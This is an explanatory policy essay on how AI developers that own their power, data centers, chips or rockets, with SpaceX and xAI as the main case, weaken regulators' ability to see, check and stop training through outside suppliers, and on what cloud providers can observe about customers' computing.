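# AI developers that own their power, rockets and data centers: what outsiders can still see and how to restore the view

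## What outside suppliers let regulators see and stop

Training the most capable AI models takes a great deal of electricity, tens of thousands of specialized chips and large buildings to house them. AI developers, the companies that train models, have often rented or bought these from other companies. Some now own their data centers, and a few have also moved into power plants or chips. SpaceX has gone furthest, into rockets and satellites.

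A company that sells to an AI developer keeps its own records of the sale, can notice when what the developer says about itself is wrong, and can stop selling. A regulator that wants to learn what a developer is doing, or to make it stop, can go through that supplier. Regulators may lose this option when the developer supplies itself.

### From electricity to model

The chain starts at a power plant. A utility, the company that runs the local network, usually delivers the electricity to a data center. There it powers the chips used for training, the long computation that produces a model, and later for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how data center operators supply the power, land, cooling and connections that let large numbers of chips work together. It adds that, with the technology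 of that year, training a large system required the chips to be physically close to one another. The chain ends with the model itself, a file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy.

One company designs the chips, another manufactures them, and others build the machines that the factories need. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that a handful of firms control these stages.

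An orbital data center consists of satellites that carry AI chips, run on solar power and send their results to Earth. It needs no utility or land, but it does need a launch company to put the chips in orbit, and that company replaces the utility and the landlord in the chain. The rest of the chain, from chip factory to model, stays much the same.

Regulators like this chain because so much of it is physical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three properties that set compute, the processing power used to train and run models, apart from data or algorithms. It is detectable, since a training run needs equipment that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, since governments can restrict access to advanced chips through export controls and licences. It is also quantifiable in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. The EU's AI Act, for example,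 puts obligations on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute has these properties whoever owns the hardware, but ownership affects whether anyone outside the company can detect, restrict or measure it.

### Three ways to get an input

*Vertical integration* means that one company owns successive stages of production that separate companies could handle. Companies usually integrate for innocent reasons. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists lower transaction costs and a more coherent service, but notes that customers find it hard to leave once their data, procedures and staff skills fit one company's system. It also notes that several models that look like rivals may depend on the same chip supplier or cloud provider (a company that rents out computing capacity). That dependence worries competition authorities, but it can help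 a regulator concerned with dangerous models because it creates a *chokepoint*, a supplier or permission the developer cannot easily do without, through which the regulator can learn about an activity or stop it.

Suppose a developer buys 200 megawatts of power for a new site from a utility it has no ties to. The two negotiate a price and sign a contract, each keeps its own copy of every invoice, and either can sue if there is a dispute.

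An AI developer can also buy power from a company that belongs to the same parent, which puts the two under *common control*. The contract and invoices may look the same as an outside supplier's, but the shared owner can set the price, rewrite the terms and settle any dispute before an outsider hears of it.

The developer can also install its own gas turbines and hire people to run them. It then buys no electricity, so there is no electricity contract, and the closest thing to an electricity invoice is the bill from its gas supplier.

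Courts treat a subsidiary as a separate company from its parent. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Rory Van Loo (2020) recounts *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 case about the cost of cleaning up a subsidiary's hazardous waste. The US Supreme Court reasoned that ownership alone did not make the parent liable under the common law; the parent had to have taken a direct part in the wrongdoing. A corporate group can therefore act, in practice, as a single company when deciding what to tell a regulator, even though a court would assess the parent's and subsidiary's liability separately.

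Supply arrangements are often mixed. A developer may generate half its electricity and buy the rest. The utility then sees only half of the site's consumption and could badly underestimate the total. A developer may also have a close partnership with a supplier it does not own. In 2024 Heim and colleagues cited OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Anthropic's to Amazon and Google as examples, and they wanted oversight to cover such cases as well as purely internal supply.

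### See, check, stop

An outside supplier can do three things for a regulator, and an ordinary household electricity account contains an example of each.

First, outside suppliers let the regulator see by holding records. An electricity bill, for example, shows who bought how much power, at which address and in which month. The utility keeps it to get paid, so the record exists even if nobody foresaw an investigation. Keeping a record is different from reporting it, however. As Heim and colleagues point out, a supplier can hold information until an authority with legal powers asks for it, or the law can require the supplier to report it without being asked when, say, a customer starts a very large training run.

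Suppliers' records can also help regulators check a customer's claims. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a site is idle, but the utility's meter shows a steady draw of 150 megawatts. The reading does not prove what the machines are computing, or even that they are computing, but the developer would need to explain the draw. The reading is useful evidence because the utility took it for reasons unrelated to the developer's claim.

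A supplier can *stop* an activity by refusing service, as a utility does when it disconnects a household. Refusal is crude because it halts the customer's harmless activities along with the harmful ones, and it works mostly as a threat. Van Loo compares a large company's refusal to deal with a smaller one to a regulator's power to revoke a licence, which can ruin a business and which regulators rarely use.

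Aviation rules already require airlines to keep records on passengers, verify who they are and deny boarding in certain cases. Banks have similar duties under anti-money-laundering rules. Heim and colleagues propose the same three functions for cloud providers, plus protection against theft.

Each function looks different once the supplier stops being a stranger:

| | Outside supplier | Company under common control | In-house |
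|---|---|---|---|
| See (a bill) | The seller keeps its own copy | Two sets of books, one owner | Internal cost entries, if the company keeps them |
| Check (a meter reading) | The seller has no need to match the buyer's story | The owner can align the two accounts | The company reads its own meter |
| Stop (a disconnection) | The seller can refuse, or obey an order to refuse | The parent company decides | The regulator has to order the developer itself to stop |

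### When an outsider is useful to a regulator

The standard theory of how suppliers can stop misconduct comes from Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986). He asked when the law should penalize people who could have prevented a wrong but neither committed it nor mainly profited from it. His gatekeepers are private parties "able to disrupt misconduct by withholding" their cooperation. The typical cases were accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, but his later summary of the idea, in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), refers to withholding "goods, services, or facilitation", which is broad enough to include a power company.

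*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) reproduces the four conditions under which Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability made sense. First, the misconduct must be serious, and penalties on the wrongdoer must be unable to deter it. Second, the gatekeeper must lack sufficient reason to step in without liability. Third, it must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers are available. Fourth, legal rules must be able to get it to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also took into account harm to innocent people, such as customers who lose a service because a supplier fearing liability becomes too cautious.

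The conditions about penalties and existing incentives help a legislator decide whether to involve a gatekeeper at all. The remaining conditions give three requirements for choosing among possible gatekeepers. The outsider must be able to notice misconduct, must have interests of its own so that it will act when its customer would rather it did not, and must be hard to replace. The second requirement is worded more loosely than Kraakman's version, since Kraakman requires only that gatekeepers "can and will" act reliably.

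How much a supplier can notice depends on what it sells. Zittrain cites Kraakman's distinction between whistleblowers, who alert the authorities; bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds; and chaperones, who know a client well enough to watch and influence what it does. A utility could be a bouncer or a whistleblower, but it would make a poor chaperone because it knows how much power a site draws and almost nothing about how the site uses it.

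### What fails when supplier and customer are one company

The ability to notice survives best when a developer owns its supplier, and may even improve. Van Loo observes that an independent supplier and its client keep secrets from each other, and that they have less need for secrecy when one buys the other. He is writing about large companies that monitor their contractors, but the point also applies to suppliers observing their clients. Engineers who run a developer's own power plant know its output to the megawatt, and they can probably find out what the data center next door is doing more easily than any utility could.

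Kraakman reviews work by Jennifer Arlen, who showed in 1994 that a company liable for its employees' crimes may monitor them too little, or not at all, if what it finds can raise its own chance of conviction. More monitoring deters some misconduct but also produces evidence against the company. An in-house supplier might therefore incriminate its own company by reading the meter, a risk that an outside supplier does not ordinarily face. The law can reduce this problem, for example by protecting the results of internal audits from use in court or by penalizing companies that fail to monitor.

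Integration eliminates the separate interests of supplier and developer. If a power company and an AI developer have the same owner, that owner bears the whole loss from a refusal to supply, and the power company's managers answer to the person they would be refusing. Laby (2006) argues in *Differentiating Gatekeepers* that financial gatekeepers who are meant to be independent of the client, with the auditor as the model case, do the job better than lawyers and others who are meant to serve the client's ends, because loyalty biases people without their knowing it. He cites the US Supreme Court's view that an auditor's role as "public watchdog" demands "total independence from the client". His evidence comes from general social psychology and his cases from capital markets, so the argument applies to turbine operators only by analogy. Still, an in-house power department is closer to its employer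 than an outside lawyer is to a client.

Outside suppliers are not fully independent either. Gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor, which Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists among the well-known flaws of relying on them. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015), written with Enron and similar scandals in mind, argues that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist mainly to sell services, not to detect misconduct. A utility that has built a substation for one enormous customer will hesitate to cut that customer off. But an outside supplier, unlike a subsidiary, has a point at which its own legal risk or reputation matters more to it than the sale.

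According to Kraakman, gatekeeping against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around" honest gatekeepers. The party that can more easily end the relationship has more leverage, as two cases from Van Loo illustrate. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to withhold its signature, and Facebook could respond by hiring another auditor. By contrast, regulators require oil companies to audit the operators of offshore platforms. The oil company is the operator's customer, and an operator that loses it may not find another.

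An AI developer that has filled a site with chips is in something like the platform operator's position towards its utility, because it can't quickly move a data center to another grid. Its dependence on a cloud provider is more open to dispute, at least once a model exists. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have made the cloud chokepoint partly obsolete, because their use does not pass through a small number of providers.

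Vertical integration is the most complete way to get around a gatekeeper, because the developer becomes its own supplier instead of looking for a more obliging one. The developer's own power plant may be physically harder to replace than a utility, especially at a site with no grid connection. But only people who work for the developer can switch the plant off, so a regulator can use this dependence only if it can give orders to the developer directly.

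Van Loo suggests that duties to police outside contractors may lead companies to buy the contractors or build their own, since a subsidiary is easier to monitor. By the same logic, heavy duties on cloud providers or utilities could give developers one more reason to own their data centers and power plants. This is an inference from other industries, and the need for power and chips probably matters far more to a developer's plans. Still, a rule that binds only outside suppliers favors developers that have none. Heim and colleagues saw this problem and wanted their scheme to cover in-house computing, so that a company could not escape it by declining to call itself a customer.

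### Three positions

On one view, regulators lose checks they rely on when a developer supplies itself. Without an outside supplier, a government has to fall back on what developers report about themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that such reports may be unreliable because developers have growing incentives to obscure the facts.

A more relaxed view is that the checks move to other agencies and suppliers. A developer with its own data center still needs chips from an industry that a few companies dominate, and one that builds power plants or launches satellites must answer to authorities that a cloud customer never has to deal with. Zittrain expected a similar shift on the internet. He thought that as file-sharing networks replaced the central websites that courts could shut down, pressure would move to the people who wrote the software.

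Some would say that regulators had little to lose, because suppliers could check on AI developers but had hardly any legal duty to do so. The American requirements that Heim and colleagues saw taking shape in 2024 concerned cloud providers' foreign customers, and President Trump revoked the order behind them, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025. On this view, the developer's legal duties matter more than who owns the infrastructure.

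These positions conflict less than they seem to, since each could be right about a different part of the supply chain. The reader can test them separately for computing, electricity and orbit by asking who outside the company still holds records, who could contradict the developer, and who could refuse to serve it.

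## Working out what a developer owns: SpaceX and its rivals

To work out which outsiders hold a developer's records or could refuse to serve it, we first need to know what the developer buys and what it supplies itself. An ownership map shows this for each input. The result is usually more mixed than headlines suggest, because they tend to describe a whole company as either vertically integrated or renting.

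### Drawing the map

The list of inputs includes fuel, power generation, the grid connection, land and buildings, chips, network links, launch, the model and the means of getting it to users. Launch matters only to developers that put hardware in orbit. It is better to list each large site separately, since a company can own one data center, lease a second and rent cloud capacity in a third.

The next step is to mark each input as owned, under common control or bought. Anything that belongs to a subsidiary counts as owned, and leases and subscriptions count as bought. If an input falls into more than one category, it needs to be split between them, with rough shares if anyone has published them. Recording the subsidiary's legal name also helps, because permits and contracts often use that name instead of the better-known one.

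The next entry is how long the developer would need to replace the input. If the developer buys the input, this time measures the supplier's leverage. If the developer owns it, a regulator can use the replacement time to estimate how much an order to shut the input down would hurt the developer.

Finally, every entry needs a date and a status: in operation, under construction or announced. AI developers sign and drop deals so quickly that an undated map is close to useless after six months.

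### The map for SpaceX

SpaceX built rockets and satellites for two decades before it became an AI developer by acquiring xAI, the company behind the Grok models, on February 2, 2026. xAI had acquired the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. eWeek's *Elon Musk Aims for Orbital Data Centers After Record-Setting Merger* (2026) relays reports that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and that xAI's shareholders received SpaceX stock.

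The merger changed control of the rockets less than one would expect from those prices. Elon Musk already controlled all three companies, so xAI and the rockets were under common control before the February merger made them part of the same company. If xAI had ordered a launch from SpaceX in January, it would not have been buying from an independent supplier.

According to eWeek, xAI was to remain a separate subsidiary after the merger, and SpaceX, which handles sensitive defense technology, had warned employees to be cautious when talking to xAI staff without security clearances. In-house engineers may often know more than an outside supplier would, but the law limits what some engineers in this group can tell each other.

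SpaceX later sold shares to the public. Much of the map below comes from its draft prospectus of June 1, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The replacement times are rough judgements, except the two years for a new data center, which is an industry benchmark that SpaceX cites.

| Input | Position | Time to replace | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and generation | Mixed: gas turbines at the sites, fuel bought | Months to years | Mid-2026 |
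| Grid connection | Bought from utilities | Years | Mid-2026 |
| Batteries | Bought from Tesla, which Musk also runs | Months | August 2026 |
| Land and buildings | Owned, by SpaceX's account | About two years for 100 megawatts | June 2026 |
| AI chips | Bought from Nvidia | Years, at this scale | August 2026 |
| Chip factory (Terafab) | Announced, with Tesla and Intel | Not in operation | October 2026 |
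| Extra computing | Bought from cloud providers | Months | June 2026 |
| Network | Starlink owned; ground links bought | Weeks to months | June 2026 |
| Launch | Owned: Falcon in service, Starship in testing | Years | June 2026 |
| Model | Owned: Grok | Years | June 2026 |
| Distribution | Owned: X and the Grok apps | Years | June 2026 |

The first of the two large computing sites, Colossus, occupies a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus II consists of data centers in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi. In June SpaceX put their combined computing capacity at about one gigawatt. In its prospectus, SpaceX says it owns and operates both sites, though it rents part of the capacity to rivals. It also lists leasing data centers among its costs, so a careful researcher would check the property records for each building.

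Outside companies matter even in the layers that SpaceX firmly owns. Most people install the X and Grok apps through Apple's and Google's app stores, and either company could remove them. SpaceX owns the Grok model, but customers could switch to a competitor if it disappeared, so the "years" in the table is a problem for SpaceX rather than for its users.

#### Rockets and satellites

SpaceX's rockets are its most striking asset but, for now, among the least relevant to its AI. SpaceX says it has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, and that about 9,600 of its Starlink internet satellites were in orbit in March 2026. Starship, the much larger rocket that its later plans depend on, had made 12 test flights by June. SpaceX expected it to start delivering payloads in the second half of the year.

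A data center in Memphis doesn't need rockets, and SpaceX doesn't expect to begin deploying satellites that carry AI chips until 2028 at the earliest. Starlink may one day connect those satellites to users, but for now the AI business relies on other telecommunications companies for internet bandwidth and cloud connections.

#### Tesla

Tesla is the hardest supplier to classify. It makes the Megapack, a battery the size of a shipping container that can steady a large site's power supply. Basenor's *SpaceX Q2 2026* (2026), relaying SpaceX's quarterly report, puts SpaceX's Megapack purchases at $295 million for the second quarter and more than $800 million since the previous year.

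Musk is chief executive of both SpaceX and Tesla. At SpaceX he can also decide shareholder votes and choose a majority of the board. At Tesla he is the largest shareholder but has no majority, and the directors must consider the interests of many other investors.

In late 2026 Tesla and SpaceX explored a merger, which would have settled the matter. Betz (2026) reported on December 7, in *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement*, that the talks had failed. Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026) valued the proposed merger at about $3.4 trillion. Each company had set up a special committee to negotiate, and the committees could not agree on valuation.

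That is decent evidence that Musk cannot simply dictate terms between the two companies, at least when a deal involves trillions of dollars and many lawyers. It is weaker evidence about a routine battery order, which may get far less scrutiny. "Affiliated" is probably the fairest label for Tesla, which is closer to SpaceX than an outside supplier would be but not under common control in the way xAI was before the merger. A regulator could ask Tesla for its sales records and expect records kept separately from SpaceX's, but it should be less confident that Tesla would contradict SpaceX or refuse to supply it.

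#### Terafab

Terafab is a plan by SpaceX and Tesla to bring chip production in-house. They announced it in March 2026, and the chipmaker Intel joined in April. The long-term goal is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year, roughly 700 times the capacity SpaceX had installed in mid-2026. In August, Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026) described a site in Grimes County, Texas, with more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space and at least 3,000 workers.

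As of June, the commitments behind these figures were weak. SpaceX had only a general framework agreement with Tesla, and each project would need its own negotiation, timetable and budget. Neither Tesla nor Intel was obliged to stay. Even with Terafab, SpaceX expected to keep buying a significant share of its computing hardware from others. A finished factory would also need new suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

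#### Nvidia

SpaceX depends on Nvidia more than on any other outsider. Its existing clusters run on Nvidia's H100, GB200 and GB300 systems, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Musk said on an earnings call in August that SpaceX would build its computing platform exclusively on Nvidia's next design, Vera Rubin (Fortune, 2026). HotHardware's *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* reports that the arrangement also covers the servers planned for orbit.

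Bavto (2026) attributes about $15.8 billion of SpaceX's $18.4 billion in second-quarter capital spending to AI computing. He does not separate chips from buildings, but chips are usually the largest cost of an AI data center.

In June SpaceX had no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers. It bought all its GPUs, the processors used for AI, by purchase order, so a supplier could decline the next order without breaking a contract. In theory, Nvidia is the outsider best placed to slow SpaceX's AI work, because nobody else could quickly supply chips on the same scale.

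Nvidia may not want to refuse SpaceX, however. Musk said that he expected to receive "a very significant percentage" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027, and few companies like to disappoint a customer of that size. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, expects Nvidia to help finance SpaceX's purchases. Nvidia would then depend on SpaceX's success for repayment as well as sales, and would have even less reason to refuse.

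### Why SpaceX wants to own so much

SpaceX says in its prospectus that owning its computing infrastructure and integrating the rest of the chain "eliminates external bottlenecks" and lets it train and improve models faster and more cheaply. External bottlenecks are often also chokepoints that regulators could use, but the company's argument doesn't depend on avoiding oversight, and the commercial reasons are strong enough to explain the strategy.

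SpaceX says it brought the first cluster at Colossus online in 122 days and the first at Colossus II in 91. It compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on an undeveloped site. The comparison somewhat favors SpaceX, because Colossus reused the shell of an existing factory, which avoided much of the construction, and a first cluster is only part of a site. Even so, 122 days is very fast, and a developer that had to wait for a landlord to plan, finance and fit out a building would struggle to match it.

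In SpaceX's cost argument, the cost of a *token*, a small piece of text or other data that a model reads or produces, depends on the model, the computing hardware and the energy. If tokens become cheaper, a developer can train more often, build larger models and let them reason for longer before answering. Better models then attract more users. SpaceX expects this process to reinforce itself, and expects to have an advantage in hardware and energy.

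SpaceX does not yet have most of those advantages. It plans to save on hardware by designing its own chips, building on its experience with custom chips for Starlink satellites, and on energy by using solar panels in orbit, where the marginal cost of power would be minimal. In mid-2026 it was buying its AI processors from Nvidia, and all its large AI clusters were on the ground.

SpaceX's construction costs are the better evidence. According to an earlier draft of the prospectus, described in Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, SpaceX built its first two Colossus II clusters for $2.7 million per megawatt, around a quarter of the industry benchmark. By June the company said only that its costs were considerably below such benchmarks. The figure appears to cover construction but not chips, so it does not mean that SpaceX gets its computing for a quarter of the usual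 price.

Scarcity may be the most persuasive reason for a company to build its own supply. SpaceX believes that chip manufacturing, data centers and power generation are now the constraints on AI's growth. Its suppliers also serve its competitors, and they could put those competitors first, raise prices at short notice or demand large payments in advance.

Still, "eliminates" is too strong. In the same prospectus, SpaceX warns investors that its AI products depend on the availability of power, water, processors and telecommunications. A company that owns its building no longer waits for a landlord, but it still has to wait for chips, and building faster may make chips the main source of delay.

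### How the other developers compare

SpaceX's rivals have also integrated, but in different parts of the supply chain. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta as combining cloud computing, models, data, software, devices and distribution in different proportions. It classes Nvidia separately, as the company that controls advanced AI processors and their software.

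The table below shows what the companies had built or announced in the physical layers by the end of 2025. Deals signed in 2026 may have made some entries out of date, so each entry should be checked before it is relied on.

| Developer | Own AI chips | Data centers | Power plants | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs its own (TPU) | Owns many, leases others | Mostly buys power; had agreed to buy Intersect, an energy developer | Buys |
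| Amazon | Designs its own (Trainium) | Owns many, leases others | Mostly buys power | Buys, for its internet satellites |
| Microsoft | Designs its own (Maia) | Owns many, leases others | Mostly buys power | None |
| Meta | Designs its own (MTIA) | Owns many, leases others | Mostly buys power | None |
| OpenAI | Announced, with Broadcom | Mostly rents | None | None |
| Anthropic | None | Rents; had announced sites with Fluidstack | None | None |

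For Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, "own chips" means processors that they design but pay other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture. All four also use Nvidia's chips. A regulator might be able to use Nvidia's sales records to work out how many processors SpaceX had added in a year. For Google, those records would be incomplete, but the regulator could in principle also ask TSMC or Broadcom, the American chip company that helps develop Google's TPUs.

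The six therefore cannot be ranked on a single scale of integration with SpaceX at the top. SpaceX is the only one that owns rockets, but it still buys all of its GPUs, while Google has been designing its own AI chips for about a decade. Which of the two is more integrated depends on whether the concern is chips or orbit.

OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, rely on outside suppliers for most inputs. Each buys computing from several companies, which creates outside records but gives any one supplier less power over it. Anthropic, for instance, uses processors from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Losing one of these suppliers would hurt it considerably, but it could probably keep operating.

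Companies that own large data centers also rent computing capacity. Google was renting it from SpaceX by the summer of 2026, although it had its own data centers and chips. SemiAnalysis describes a buyer, apparently Microsoft, that had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of capacity so far that year, worth more than $300 billion. Most of that capacity was not due until late 2027 and 2028. If this is right, one of the world's largest data center owners had contracted with outside suppliers for several times the capacity SpaceX had at the time.

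No developer owns every layer. All of them depend on a few chip factories, which in turn depend on a few makers of machinery. Integration changes which layers a developer owns and which it leaves to suppliers, and the division differs from company to company.

### Where maps go wrong

The most common mistake is to count announced facilities as if they were already built. Terafab and orbital data centers are both easy to miscount this way. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reads as if work were well under way, but two months after the August announcements, Frank (2026), in *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory*, still called Terafab a proposed facility. In February, eWeek described the merged SpaceX as controlling everything from launch to orbital power generation, at least two years before the company expected to deploy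 its first AI satellite.

It is easy to make the same error with figures for computing capacity, and one earnings call can produce several. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts in place at the end of June 2026 and expected to pass two gigawatts by the end of the year. For the end of 2027, Fortune reported a "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts, or close to 15 allowing for delays. The Decoder reported from the same call that capacity would be closer to ten gigawatts than to five.

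The two figures need not conflict, because the 20 gigawatts referred to power and cooling, which a company can install before the chips arrive. But only the 1.4 gigawatts should appear on the map as built, with the rest on a separate line with its date. The map should still include plans, because a regulator that wants a say in a power plant or a launch is better off knowing about it before construction than after.

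Minority stakes pose a different problem, because a developer can hold one without controlling the company. *Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025) counts more than 6,000 companies that Google has acquired, supported or invested in, but only a little over 250 of these are acquisitions. The paper raises the concern that the wider network gives Google influence that competition authorities overlook. That may well be right, but such influence does not let Google decide what a company puts in its records or whom it serves. An ownership map that marked all 6,000 companies as Google's would therefore be wrong about most of them.

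Some of the companies discussed here also own shares in others. Google invested in SpaceX in 2015. Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI, and the merger converted that stake into less than 1% of SpaceX, according to Teslarati's *Investor's Corner*. Neither stake gives its owner control of SpaceX. Musk is the important link between Tesla and SpaceX, and would remain so even if Tesla sold all its SpaceX shares.

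Options are easy to mistake for acquisitions. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor, which makes AI coding software, at a $60 billion valuation. If SpaceX did not buy Cursor, it would owe the company $10 billion in fees, a strong incentive to complete the purchase. But as of the June prospectus, Cursor was still an independent company with its own records, and the map for that date should show it as one.

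Companies and journalists routinely describe a data center as belonging to whoever uses it, which makes leases easy to mistake for ownership. For example, in October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in which funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would own 80% and Meta 20%, with Meta leasing the buildings. Although Meta plans to fill Hyperion with its own machines, the campus belongs on an ownership map as a lease plus a minority stake.

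Recording Hyperion as owned would leave out its landlord, which is an outside supplier. Counting announced projects as built, or minority stakes as control, causes similar errors. Each of these mistakes makes the developer look more self-sufficient than it is, and a regulator may then give up on suppliers it could still have used.

Company descriptions can skew the map in the same direction. In its summary for investors, SpaceX says it has "full ownership of training infrastructure". Among the risks, it discloses that it relies on cloud providers for part of its AI computing, under multi-year commitments that it cannot cancel. Both statements can be true if the rented machines only run finished models. But someone who read only the summary would miss the outside suppliers, which hold contracts, invoices and usage records.

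The opposite error, missing a tie between a developer and its supplier, is rarer and occurs mostly with affiliates. Tesla is a separate listed company, so a map drawn from corporate registers alone would show SpaceX's purchases of Tesla batteries as ordinary purchases from an unrelated supplier.

SpaceX's accounts can mislead readers about when it acquired xAI, even when every figure is correct. Because Musk controlled SpaceX, xAI and X before they merged, SpaceX restated its past accounts to include all three. Its 2025 results therefore show an AI business with $3.2 billion in revenue, although SpaceX did not own xAI at any point that year. A reader who used those accounts to work out ownership would date the merger at least a year too early.

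## Computing: what a cloud provider sees and what is lost without one

A cloud provider can learn more about an AI developer's computing than any other outside supplier. A utility knows how much electricity a site draws and Nvidia knows how many chips it shipped, but a cloud provider can also tell how a customer uses the rented machines from hour to hour. Cloud providers have this information about OpenAI and Anthropic, but much less of it about SpaceX, which trains Grok mostly on its own machines.

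### What a provider learns, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to rent 20,000 AI chips for three months. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, and that chips are scarce enough that customers have to ask in advance. So before any machine starts, the provider has the customer's legal name, address and bank details, and knows who negotiated the deal.

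A cloud provider also sees what hardware each customer orders. A customer that orders tens of thousands of AI chips joined by very fast links is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run.

Once the machines are running, the provider can count chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours the customer has them. Multiplying chip-hours by the chip's speed gives a ceiling on the computing the customer can have done. If each of the 20,000 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second, the ceiling for 90 days is about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the 10^25 at which the EU's duties begin. The training run itself would use less, because chips don't work at full speed for three months and developers also use a lot of computing for experiments and revisions. Egan and Heim put the total at perhaps two to four times the final training run. Even a provider that knows only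 the ceiling can use it to rule customers out, because a customer whose ceiling is below a legal threshold cannot have crossed it on those machines.

The provider can then look at how the machines behave. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. Inference looks different because requests and answers travel to and from users, and demand varies with the time of day. In six interviews with commercial providers, Heim and colleagues heard that many already collect such measurements to keep their services running well.

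Software can do some of the sorting. Researchers trained classifiers on a public MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips, and the classifiers distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Other classifiers did well using only power consumption data. These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, and nobody was trying to hide anything. An error rate of 5% may also be too high if every error means reporting an innocent customer to the government. A provider would do better to treat an alarm as a reason to ask the customer what it is doing.

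Cloud providers do not normally see a customer's code, data or model settings, because customers insist on services designed that way. Without this information, a provider cannot tell whether a model was trained on virology papers or customer-service chats, or whether the developer ran a safety test it had promised. The provider can tell roughly how large a training run was and when it took place, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous.

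The first three columns below follow Heim and colleagues. The last column is an inference about what happens to the same information when the developer owns the machines.

| Information | What it helps to establish | Can the customer disguise it? | If the developer owns the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Who is using the machines | Often, with false details | The owner's identity is usually public |
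| Chips and hours rented | The most computing the customer can have done | Hardly, as the provider keeps the count | The chip seller knows the number sold; only the developer knows the hours |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the job is training or inference | Partly, at the price of slower work | The developer knows; a utility may know the site's total power |
| Activity of individual chips | The same, in more detail | Partly, at the same price | Only the developer knows |
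| Code, data, model settings | What the model is for | The provider does not normally collect it | Only the developer knows |

The biggest loss is the provider's count of chip-hours (second row). That count is good evidence because the customer can't alter it, but a developer that runs its own data center keeps the count itself.

As with power plants, in-house engineers can know more than an outside supplier, and part of the reason is technical. SpaceX contrasts its clusters with "third-party environments that impose multiple abstraction layers" between the model and the processors. It runs its software close to the chips and schedules jobs itself, which it says uses the hardware more efficiently. Those layers are part of what keeps a cloud provider's staff from seeing a customer's work. A developer that runs its own clusters without them can see the training data, the code and the power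 meter.

### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues turn seeing, checking and stopping, plus protection against theft, into four roles for providers.

As *securers*, providers protect models and data against theft. They already lock and guard buildings, keep the hardware's built-in software up to date, separate customers from one another and run firewalls. Customers are generally responsible for the rest, including their own staff and passwords.

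As *record keepers*, cloud providers retain selected facts about who used how much computing. After an accident, investigators could use these records to find out which company trained the model involved, even if that company kept poor records itself.

As *verifiers*, cloud providers compare a customer's account of its computing with its actual use of the machines. A developer might declare that it trained several models, each too small to trigger a reporting duty, when it trained one large one. The provider could check this account against the pattern of use and report any mismatch to a regulator.

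As *enforcers*, cloud providers restrict service. Any provider can do this crudely today by closing an account. A provider could also slow a job down, reduce the number of chips, or refuse to start a very large run until the customer proves that it has notified the government. In 2024, a provider could not block one model and leave the customer's other work alone unless it looked at the customer's code or data.

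A customer can get around all of this by dividing its work among several providers, so that each sees only a part that looks harmless. Bank customers do the same when they split a large payment to stay under a reporting limit. Splitting AI training this way has been expensive, because developers want one large, tightly connected cluster. Providers could catch it by sharing information, but Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other, and they ask the government for guidance.

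#### Identifying the customer

Egan and Heim's own proposal is narrower and would be easier for an agency to administer. It borrows from the "know your customer" rules that require banks to check who their clients are. The duties would begin at a threshold of total computing, set at about the amount used for the leading models of the time, so they would affect only a handful of customers. Providers would track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity check would lose access.

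The check would cover the company's registration, its directors and its *beneficial owners* (the people who ultimately control it or own at least a quarter of it). The provider would ask in general terms what the computing was for and watch for use that didn't fit the answer. It would report customers with high-risk features listed by the government, such as unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern.

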